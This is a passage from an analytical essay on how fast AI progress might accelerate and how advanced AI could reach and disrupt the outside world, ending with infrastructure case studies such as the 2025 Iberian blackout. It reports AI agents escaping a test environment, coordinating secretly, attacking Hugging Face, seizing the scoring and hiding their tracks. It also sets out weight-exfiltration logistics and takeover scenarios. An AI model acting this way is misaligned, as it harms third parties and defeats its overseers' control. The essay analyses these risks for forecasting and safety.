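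The METR survey of technical workers mentioned earlier gives another reason for caution. Respondents reported a median speedup of 3 times, well above the gain they reported in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of past research in which people overestimated such gains. Code output can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic said its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, estimated from that figure that their productivity had risen by a factor of somewhat more than 2.

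### Rival explanations

Toby Ord read the same index scores differently. One of the models behind the steeper line, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4, Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* for 80,000 Hours. Benjamin Todd had raised a similar possibility before METR's study, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mythos cost about 5 times as much to use, which suggested a model about 5 times as large. A company can make such a jump early, but it can't keep making jumps that large at the same rate.

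The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were the main evidence left after the redactions, not METR's main evidence overall. That is true, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. A little independent support comes from the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who tested METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it and came away convinced.

Two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's statement about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The economists' analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI. If most of it came from higher spending, Anthropic would have to keep raising its spending faster than before to sustain the pace.

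Some acceleration seems likely, because it remains even after Ord's correction. Its size is much less certain, and METR's claim about the cause is the hardest part for others to check.

### OpenAI's figures

In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), an update to a September report. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. Dividing OpenAI's figure by Epoch AI's gives a speed-up of about 1.2, compared with METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic.

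The 1.2 is only a rough comparison, because the two figures come from different versions of the index and the overlap between their periods would hide part of any recent acceleration. The gap between the companies also looks smaller beside the 1.4 that METR obtained with all developers included. Still, if the pace had doubled across the whole industry, OpenAI's figure should have been higher.

OpenAI's agents have improved quickly at research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the gain may reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to hand over. Success also varied widely by type of work:

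| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The company's use of agents grew much faster than its index. iXBT reports that agents' work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, research labour, including the researcher's own day, would have more than quadrupled, from 1.5 to 6.7 days. The index shows no comparable jump. Some of the agents' work may not have reached a finished model yet, and some probably consisted of failed attempts and repeated checks.

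In a survey, 101 research staff were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, that answer means a team of 60 with agents would do as well as a team of 100 without them, so the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. That is far below the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The question was hypothetical, and a team that loses colleagues loses their knowledge as well as their hours. But people may well answer more carefully when they have to name something they would give up than when they are asked how much faster they feel.

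OpenAI's researchers said people still came up with nearly all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some pretraining specialists said they had worked out parts with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them doubted that the human advantage in choosing ideas would last.

### Why a doubled pace is not self-sustaining

A company can work at twice its former pace without continuing to speed up. If Anthropic held that doubled pace for three years, it would make as much progress as it formerly made in six. If its pace instead doubled each year, from 2 to 4 to 8 times the former pace, it would make fourteen years' worth. METR measured a change from one slope to a steeper one, with some signs that certain growth rates had risen further since.

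Self-sustaining acceleration, as defined earlier, also requires the pace to keep rising while the numbers of people and chips stay constant. Anthropic's inputs were still growing, so the data can't show whether the pace would keep rising without that growth. A doubled pace also doesn't establish that AI meets the condition of about 15% more research productivity per index point.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how large AI's contribution must be if METR is right. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted text. Her argument has three steps:

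- **From overall progress to algorithms.** Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. Compute still supplies one, so algorithms must supply three. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
- **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and substitute for each other moderately well, research output grows with the square root of labour. A gain of 2 to 3 times in output then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
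- **From reaching the pace to holding it.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, Cotra thinks, the labour gain may need to be about 10 times.

She notes that this closely matches the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR gives those reports little weight and OpenAI's staff valued their agents much lower. The second step also assumes the borderline case in the earlier table of labour and compute. In the table's complements case, unlimited labour would only double research output, short of the 2.5 to 3 times Cotra thinks is needed. So if METR is right about both the pace and its cause, chips limit research less than that case implies.

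Cotra's third step is the main reason a doubled pace could fade. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year, and research effort had to triple each year to sustain that. At twice the pace, efficiency grows ninefold a year, and effort has to grow ninefold too. If hiring and new chips still only triple effort each year, AI's contribution must also triple each year to hold the new pace, and must grow faster than that for progress to accelerate again. METR's evidence covers about a year, which is too short to show whether the doubled pace would fade, hold or increase.

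METR looked for limits on algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of any. Its understanding of those limits changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked.

### The forecasts that followed

Within days, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that METR's study made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Cotra says only that superintelligence within a year follows "naively" if the acceleration compounds,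 which is weaker than a prediction.

These three forecasts all respond to the same redacted study, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's automation index. In his projection, quoted by Mowshowitz, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and research might be close to fully automatic by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published values, under 1% in February and 26% in August, reaches 100% in early 2028, so Todd's dates require the index to rise faster than it has so far. The rise might instead flatten, because the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate.

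*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described a similar speed-up, with the pace of AI research doubling in early 2027. Reality is a few months ahead of the scenario on this measure, if METR is right, but well behind it on another.

That second measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. On METR's software tests, the horizon at 80% success rose from seconds at the start of 2020 to 4 hours by early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark horizons with records of real work. He finds that at 80% success, AI handles tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The usual extrapolation from benchmark scores gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, and he says the original *AI 2027*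 forecast is too high by a factor of more than 100.

Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. His figures also depend heavily on the 80% standard. The same OpenAI data show agents finishing 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, a useful rate when someone can quickly spot and discard the failures. Leaving an agent alone with a training run requires the 80% standard.

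A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so closing the gap would take about 25 points. That would take 21 months at Epoch's 14 points a year, or about 11 months at twice that rate. Naam would reject this calculation because he finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. If so, the gap is widening, and extrapolations from benchmarks will keep giving dates that are too early. Four months of data from one company can't establish this, but they measure the kind of work that would have to speed up in a takeoff.

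### Why the date stays uncertain

Even a correct estimate of today's pace gives only a rough date for any future ability. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 means one year now brings as much progress as 1.3 to 3 years did before. Nobody knows how much more progress is needed to reach a system that could take over AI research. The table gives the wait in months for three possible amounts, assuming the pace stays constant.

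| Distance in years of former progress | Pace of 1.3 | Pace of 2 | Pace of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 37 | 24 | 16 |

Even if the distance were known to be two years, the waiting time could be anywhere from 8 to 18 months. If the distance could be anywhere from one to four years, the waiting time could be 4 to 37 months. Any further acceleration or slowdown would widen that range again.

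The distance is hard to estimate because a smooth rise in a score can produce a sudden change in what a system can do. Suppose a research project has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the project 12% of the time. At 95%, it completes the project 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. A forecaster who knew the success rate per step could predict the completion rate in this example, but real projects don't have a known number of steps, and agents can sometimes notice a mistake and recover.

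Anthropic could not date its own crossing of such a point to within about four months, even with a numerical definition and all the data. Its safety policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as its fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI plausibly the reason. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it said in a later filing that it had.

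Outsiders also work from old information. Three of the internal models in METR's study were still unreleased when METR published. One had finished training in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October. Someone tracking only public models would have missed all three, and would see their combined progress as a single jump if Anthropic released the last one.

People respond to forecasts, which can make the forecasts wrong. In an interview on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI's help to a change that lets someone who used to drive at 60 miles an hour drive at 200. He suggested driving at only 90 while working out how to do it safely. If those were real rates of progress, a milestone two years away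 at the old speed would arrive after about 7 months at full speed and 16 at the chosen speed. The numbers are only a metaphor, but the trend line is a poor guide to what a company will do next if the company can choose its pace. OpenAI has moved staff towards safety work and paused some training. A warning could also speed up development if a rival takes it as evidence that it is falling behind and drops its own precautions.

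### Days or months

None of this evidence shows that AI progress is unpredictable from day to day. At the top of METR's range, AI progresses as much in one week as it used to in three. If the former rate was 14 index points a year, that is about 0.8 of a point, less than the one-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. An observer with access to the newest internal models would usually find next week's best model very similar to this week's.

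Forecasting errors so far have been much larger than that, and they built up slowly. Greenblatt expected 2026 to bring at most 1.3 years of progress at the former pace. If METR's estimate of 1.9 years is right, he was off by at least seven months of progress. That is a serious error for anyone planning safeguards, but regular measurement can catch such an error partway through the year.

A takeoff could in theory reach a point where days matter. Rodriguez describes a sequence in which two years of former progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the time kept halving, the seventh step would take less than six days, but it would begin only after about 719 days. By then people with access would have seen the pace of progress double six times. Minimum cycle times make even this sequence doubtful, since a model that takes months to train can't have a successor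 every week.

Outsiders can still be surprised within a day if a company releases a model it has used privately for months, or if a court or newspaper reveals one. That surprise comes from secrecy, which a rule requiring companies to disclose internal models would shorten. A real jump could also surprise them, if one discovery carried a system past an important threshold overnight. The published measurements can't exclude such a jump, because METR's study covers a single year and the index averages many tasks, but they contain no example of one. METR does warn that it can't rule out much faster progress within six months, but that is a much longer period than a day.

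## How a more capable AI would reach the outside world

An AI model could gain access to systems outside the laboratory in three ways. A firm or government may deploy it, a person may use it to cause harm, or AI agents may act without authorisation. Each route requires some mix of accounts, money, machines and human labour, which can take anywhere from seconds to years to obtain.

### Deliberate deployment

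The organisation that deploys an AI gives it access to the outside world. An employee opens an account, connects the AI to some files and decides what it may do without asking for approval. For simple office work, this setup takes minutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, opens with assistants that can order a takeaway but ask the customer to confirm the purchase.

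Connecting an AI to a whole business takes much longer. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, assumes in one scenario that complex business processes take years to absorb AI. CFG's *The future of AI* explains that meaningful use requires customised software, security reviews and staff training. That scenario is about AI progress stalling, so its assumption is weak evidence about a takeoff. But Kokotajlo and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, also describe delays. In their story, the US Department of Defense starts contracting directly with the leading AI company in late 2026, and its bureaucracy and procurement process slow the work down.

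Once an AI has access to a system, its mistakes can take effect immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI 157: Burn the Boats* quotes a Financial Times report about an Amazon tool that could act on a user's behalf. According to the newspaper's sources, the tool selected "delete and recreate the environment" as the best course. It needed no exceptional ability to cause trouble, because it already had permission to act. Several employees said this was the second service disruption in recent months to centre on one of Amazon's AI tools.

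### Misuse by people

A person who misuses an AI already has money and accounts and can do physical work, so the AI only has to supply knowledge or digital labour. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, compares several kinds of attack in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. Individuals, criminal gangs and states all carry out cyberattacks, for which information is the main obstacle. Attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are very rare, because the attacker also has to obtain materials, make the weapon and distribute it without anyone noticing. Among these, Barak thinks biological weapons may depend most on information, so AI advice could remove the most delay there, although the physical work would still take time.

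The attacker also needs an AI that will help. A commercial service may refuse, and its operator may be monitoring how it is used. Barak expects the fear of detection to deter people more than refusals do, since a spy who risks only a refusal can try again. An open-weight model removes that fear because anyone can download it and run it privately.

One of CFG's fictional endings shows how quickly such a model could spread. An open-weight developer matches the leading company's breakthrough after four months and releases the model with protections against harmful retraining. By December 2027 a research group has removed the protections. Ransomware attacks then overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments, mainly through their number, since they are often crude. The dates are invented, and CFG doesn't describe the attacks leading to empty shelves. But the scenario is realistic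 in having the damage start with small organisations that have weak security, a feature many takeover scenarios lack.

Barak expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers in the long run. If writing code costs almost nothing, companies can afford to fix old bugs, and a small hospital could run automated security day and night. He concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner. In a fast takeoff, that head start could matter more than the defenders' long-run advantage, because a defence that takes two years to install is little help against AI abilities that are only a month old.

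Someone misusing AI can also take control of physical devices without spending much money. Mowshowitz's newsletter describes how Sammy Azdoufal used Claude to work out how to steer his robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller, and accidentally gained control of 7,000 vacuum cleaners. Azdoufal reported the flaw, and the company fixed it within two days. Vacuum cleaners can't do much harm, but a single flaw exposed all 7,000, which their owners had already bought and installed.

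### Unauthorised action by agents

Agents that act without permission can use the resources their developer has given them or find their own. Using the developer's resources is much quicker, because agents running in a data centre already have chips and electricity, and some have a network connection.

Leaving the data centre is harder. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and in *AI 2027* they fill a file of several terabytes. Copying 5 terabytes would take about 11 hours at one gigabit per second, or 67 minutes at ten. To run, the copy would need at least 17 linked high-end AI chips, if each has 0.3 terabytes of memory. The model could rent them if it had an account and a source of money, or steal them if it could hide the heavy use from their owner. It might therefore escape within hours but still have far less computing power than the copies it left behind.

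Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines an AI that has established itself on stolen compute, possibly spread over many sites. For physical tasks, he writes, it would need robots or people willing to work for it. He gives the example of gloves that track hand movements and fingertip force, which a rogue AI might pay people to wear. Hiring someone for an errand can take an hour, but staffing a warehouse takes an ordinary employer weeks. Each person an AI hires might also become suspicious and tell somebody.

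### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of new models. METR, which investigated independently and reported in August, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

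The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and on the 20th, a week after it ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on the Daily Mail's coverage, quotes Christiano's account that the agents tried to cover their tracks inside OpenAI. He also said that in less than a week they effectively controlled parts of the internal system and had secured high scores.

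This is strong evidence that agents can take unauthorised action faster than the people responsible for them can respond. The agents didn't have to wait for a customer, a contract or a budget, because OpenAI had supplied everything they needed. But the nine days from first attack to attribution is only one observation, so it may not be typical. The victim was a technology company, well placed to notice an intrusion, and a small water utility might have taken longer. OpenAI had also set the agents a hacking task, so the incident doesn't show that agents asked to schedule deliveries would behave the same way.

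The incident fell far short of a takeover. OpenAI could still contain the agents because they had not established themselves independently. They had no robots or human allies, and they did not cut off anyone's food or electricity. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano says this and similar events caused "very small-scale harms". The introduction to Christiano's November lectures names two further escalations that the incident lacked: agents that saw people as obstacles and agents that had the ambition to take over fully.

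Christiano worries about the same failure in a much stronger system. Mowshowitz sets out Christiano's reasoning in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). An AI trained to get high scores may find that controlling the scoring is its best option. People would undo that if they noticed, so the AI has a reason to compromise the whole company, and then to protect its hold on the company from everyone else. At some point the company might be unable to bear the consequences of removing it.

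Mowshowitz accepts the logic but thinks many people will doubt that such an incident would snowball. He writes that it could stop if the AI got its reward and lost interest, if it decided that going further was too risky, or if people noticed before the damage became irreversible. The July incident is good evidence for the first step of such an escalation, because the agents did take control of the scoring. There is much less evidence in it for the later steps, which would require agents to keep working together against people long after the test had ended.

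### Three published scenarios

*AI 2027* gives the most detailed timeline. In early 2026, AI assistance makes a fictional company's algorithms improve 50% faster. Later that year, AI has taken some jobs, the stock market has risen 30%, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this last change could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

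In that story, AI gets most of its access to the outside world because companies and governments deploy it. Companies want the productivity, and governments fear losing a race with their rivals. In the ending where the race continues, AI systems run special economic zones full of robots and factories in 2028, while people enjoy new products and generous payments for lost jobs. In mid-2030 the AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Even in one of the best-known fast scenarios, about two and a half years pass between superintelligence and the use of force. The scenario covers jobs and armed forces at length but contains little about how food or housing would hold up during the change.

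Paul Christiano, who gave his second Hinton Lecture in Toronto on 10 November 2026, describes a scenario that is closer in time but less precise. He defines a takeover as AI systems being in charge, so that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a person facing the US military. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees a high risk of this within three years, and some risk within 6 to 18 months. He says any number is a subjective opinion, because no past events are similar enough to base one on.

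24 Chasa relays a scenario in which the takeover starts in one company and spreads across the internet and other organisations, and the AI wins over some people. BetaKit lists the means as cyberattacks, manipulation, new weapons and commandeered robots or infrastructure. Shutting the AI down would be difficult because many people would have to agree to it while the AI disrupted their coordination, and because anyone who stopped using AI would fall behind those who carried on. The published accounts give odds for the whole process but no timetable for the separate steps. Christiano says that such systems would prefer everything people rely on to be hacked or manipulated, and people to be distracted. He warns in his first lecture that many might die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if people could not keep their environment habitable, but he doesn't say there which supply would fail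 first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Barak's summary, Sable wants to escape, manipulates its own training to keep this aim, and gets copies of itself out of the company. It then creates a virus. People desperate for a cure give it computing power and physical resources, which it uses to make itself more intelligent. Finally, it uses robots or nanotechnology (machines at the scale of molecules) in ways that leave the Earth uninhabitable.

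Sable escapes without authorisation, but people later give it much of its access voluntarily, because the epidemic gives them an urgent reason to deploy it. The urgency speeds up adoption that would otherwise be slow. The summary gives no timeline, and it attributes the collapse of daily life to disease, not to failures in food or power supply. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one illustration. They are confident about how it would end but much less confident about how events would get there.

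The three scenarios rest on different mixtures of evidence and assumption:

| Scenario | What its authors argue for | What they assume or extrapolate |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Trends in compute, algorithms and test scores continue through 2026, and AI then speeds up its own research | The developer doesn't stop a deceptive AI in time, and rivalry keeps governments handing over access |
| Christiano | Training already produces AI that cheats and hides it, and progress has recently accelerated | Far stronger agents would fail in the same way and go on to fight human control |
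| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training gives AI aims that its makers didn't choose | One AI gets far enough ahead to design a virus and new machines that work |

Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story of Sable, because it relies less on a sudden jump and more on a chain of improving systems inside believable institutions. He still thinks its scenario is becoming less likely. In his view, today's models fail in ways related to their assigned task, such as cheating at it, and don't secretly pursue unrelated aims, so a second AI with different instructions can monitor the first without joining it.

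The Hugging Face agents partly fit this description, since they were trying to get a good score. It is less reassuring that hundreds of them cooperated, although they were all taking part in the same evaluation. The incident doesn't show whether an AI assigned to guard them would have helped them instead, which is the question that matters for Barak's argument.

### The case that adoption is slow

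The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing better methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Even if invention becomes very fast, people still have to redesign their work, learn what the products do badly and decide who is liable for mistakes.

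Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because replacing a steam engine with a motor changed little until owners also rearranged the building and the work inside it. In one survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After such a failure, a hospital has good reason to spend months checking the next product.

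This evidence is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Electrifying a factory required new wiring and machinery, whereas a firm that already uses an AI service can switch to a better model almost immediately. The 2024 survey also came before agents could do much unsupervised work. OpenAI's researchers have since adopted agents quickly, though few workplaces could adopt AI as easily as a company that makes it. The sepsis example is stronger evidence, because a hospital can't know that a new AI is reliable until someone has tested it on patients' cases.

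### Action that doesn't wait for adoption

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an attacker doesn't need the victim to have adopted AI. A council that has never bought an AI product still has email, a payroll and a billing system, and an AI could attack all of them. The Hugging Face incident supports this reply, because the agents targeted an organization that had not deployed them.

Slow adoption can even increase the danger. Barak's automated security staff protect only the organisations that install them, and hospitals and town halls that can't afford security specialists today are likely to install them late. An attacker with a new model can target any organisation that is still unprotected.

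The reply works best for breakdown, since a ransomware attack can stop a distributor from processing orders without any cooperation from its staff. Running the distributor would still require its drivers and suppliers to cooperate. An attack that takes three days is therefore not evidence that an AI could run, let alone rebuild, a food supply that quickly.

An AI's ability to use physical force also depends on which technology people have already adopted. It could commandeer delivery robots only in a city that had them, and it couldn't give orders directly through a military system that still relied on officers to pass them on. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would provide real protection here, but that protection would weaken as robot production grew and armed forces automated more decisions.

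Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a dangerous AI would probably fail at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. The July incident can support either side. Agents caused harm outside the company without earning anyone's trust, but the harm was small, people discovered it, and OpenAI paused some training afterwards. The argument therefore depends on failures staying small enough to learn from. If a model improved greatly between two incidents, people might be unable to contain the second.

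### Many failures at once

Barak doubts that a single event would be the cause if the transition to advanced AI went badly. He guesses that it would be a "hot mess", in which several problems that might each be manageable combine into a disaster. He compares this to the First World War, which had many causes and one immediate trigger, and became a conflict that nobody had intended.

In his example, people blame AI for large job losses and turn against it. Data centre construction slows, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and keeps new models from the public, so only the AI laboratories and national security agencies have them. Rumours about these hidden systems alarm China, which starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side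 believes it has a temporary military advantage and is tempted to strike first.

This scenario doesn't require an AI to escape or want anything. Agents act without authority in only one or two incidents, which feed the rumours. The sequence has no dates, though Barak is thinking of roughly the next decade. It could build up over years and then end in a very fast war, so even a gradual scenario can include a sudden loss of security.

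Barak's judgement is hard to test, partly because the category is so broad. He describes it as both "none of the above" and "all of the above", which makes it more likely than any narrow scenario almost by definition. His judgement also applies only if things go badly, and he thinks they will more likely go well. The mechanism is still plausible, because the same engineers and officials would have to deal with several problems at once, drawing on the same emergency budgets.

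A fast takeoff would make such overlaps more common. Suppose five unrelated failures occur at random times and each takes a month to repair. The chance that at least two overlap is about 16% if the failures are spread over ten years, and about 87% if they all happen within one year. Real failures would be linked, which would usually raise both figures. For example, an attack that stops card payments also makes it harder for a shop to restock.

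## Electricity, communications and payments

Shops, heated homes and police forces all depend on electricity, phone networks and payment systems, and most have problems within hours of losing any of the three. When phone and data networks fail, supermarkets can't take card payments and people can't call the police. An AI could therefore disrupt daily life by interfering with these systems, without acting directly on farms, houses or police stations.

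These networks also depend on one another, so the breakdown of one can bring down others in a cascading failure. AI played no part in the three failures below, but they show how long each stage of breakdown and recovery can take.

### How a power cut spreads

Even with a working phone, sending a message requires power at every link, from the nearest mast to the messaging company's servers, a telecommunications engineer told Science Media Centre Spain (2025). Batteries at the masts last a few hours, though some operators have much better backup than others. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) compared Portuguese mobile networks in the 2025 blackout and found that strong backup power greatly reduced the damage at one operator, while another with little backup suffered a widespread collapse.

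Payments and fuel supplies fail sooner. Filling stations need electricity to pump fuel from their tanks, and during the same blackout most Spanish stations could sell nothing for several hours, according to *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) by CNMC, Spain's competition and energy regulator. Shops' card systems also failed, and refineries stopped. Hospital generators mostly worked, though a few started late or had trouble getting fuel in the first hours.

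Spain's fuel reserves provide at least 92 days of cover, which is the number of days a stock lasts at the current rate of use and resupply. The regulator warns that a longer power cut could have made it impossible to pump the fuel out of storage, because some generators in the supply chain could run for only a limited time and some sites had no generator.

Water usually lasts longer. Taps fed by a raised tank keep running until the tank is empty, often after about a day. But the upper floors of a tower block that rely on an electric pump in the basement lose water as soon as the power fails.

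CNMC found that the blackout disrupted telecommunications, which made it harder for electricity companies to coordinate the repair. Longer-lasting batteries at phone masts can therefore shorten a power cut as well as keep people in touch.

A planned Spanish decree would set minimum backup times. In June 2026, the government said it expected to approve the decree by the end of the year (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil*, 2026). The table applies those times to the 2025 blackout, which began at 12:33.

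| Part of the phone network | Planned backup | When it would have run out | Spanish demand reconnected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masts covering 75% of the population | 4 hours | 16:33 | Less than half |
| Regional centres | 12 hours | 00:33 the next day | About half or more |
| National control centres | 24 hours | 12:33 the next day | More than 99.9% |

So even under the new rule, many people would have lost their signal that afternoon, several hours before their electricity returned. Operators would also have three years to reach the 75% target. Because the target is based on population rather than area, the regulator expects that rural areas might get no extra backup.

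### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* says more than 50 million people lost power, while heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* gives a figure of around 60 million people affected.

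The cause was excessive voltage. Power lines that carry little current tend to raise the voltage, and generators or special equipment have to counteract this by absorbing reactive power. If the voltage still rises too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage. That leaves fewer generators to hold the voltage down, so it rises further and more of them disconnect.

On 28 April this chain reaction took less than half a minute. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence:

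- **12:32:57.** Generators near Granada disconnect, and the grid loses 355 megawatts.
- **12:33:16.** Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz.
- **12:33:17.** A further 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces.
- **12:33:19.** The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21.** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect.

The complete collapse came at 12:33:24, according to ENTSO-E's preliminary account (2025). Those first three losses totalled 2,010 megawatts, about 8% of Spain's lost demand, which the engineering site Digital Substation puts at 25,638 megawatts.

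Nobody could have stopped the collapse by hand in 27 seconds. Spain had equipment that could absorb reactive power, but staff switched it on and off manually, and about 42% of its capacity was not connected at 12:32. According to the official Spanish inquiry, published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, the grid operator had called up another power station after unusual swings in the grid around midday, but the station needed an hour and a half to start and the grid collapsed before it was ready. The automatic defences then cut off customers to balance supply and demand, which left the lines carrying even less current and may have pushed the voltage higher.

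The inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack. It did find weak login security, missing activity records and poor separation between office computers and the systems that control equipment, faults it called fairly common in any industry.

### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because it runs their pumps, fans and controls. Restoring a dead grid therefore begins with either a line from a neighbouring grid that still has electricity or a black-start plant, which can start without outside power. In Spain the black-start plants are hydroelectric.

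Engineers build a small separate grid, called an island, around each starting point. They add some generation, then some customers, and repeat. Connecting too many customers at once can make the island collapse, so progress is slow at first. When two islands are stable, engineers match their frequency and voltage and join them.

The Spanish inquiry and ENTSO-E record how this went:

| Time | Event |
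|---|---|
| 12:44 | Power arrives from France |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | The first Spanish customers reconnect, using 31 megawatts |
| 14:34 | The Moroccan supply drops out, and engineers restart the southern island |
| 15:14 | The first Spanish thermal generating unit rejoins the grid |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Spain's main islands join up |
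| About 22:30 | Half of Spanish demand is back, though the inquiry's own timeline puts this about an hour later |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

A little over half an hour after the collapse, Spain had reconnected about 0.1% of its lost demand. Reconnecting half took at least ten hours, and the rest took about eight more. Power also came back unevenly. At about 17:00, when most of the country still had no electricity, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that power was back in parts of ten regions.

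Portugal found it harder to restore power because its only land neighbour had also lost power. It waited more than three and a half hours for its first black-start plant to work. Engineers then used a line from Spain at 18:36 to speed up the rest of the work. In Spain, according to La Moncloa, several plants that were legally required to start without outside power couldn't do so reliably and had to wait for power from elsewhere. Distribution companies also could not operate some substations remotely, so crews had to drive to them.

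Fortunately, the equipment survived. Protective devices disconnected one generator after another, which spread the blackout but also prevented damage to the generators and left them ready to restart.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

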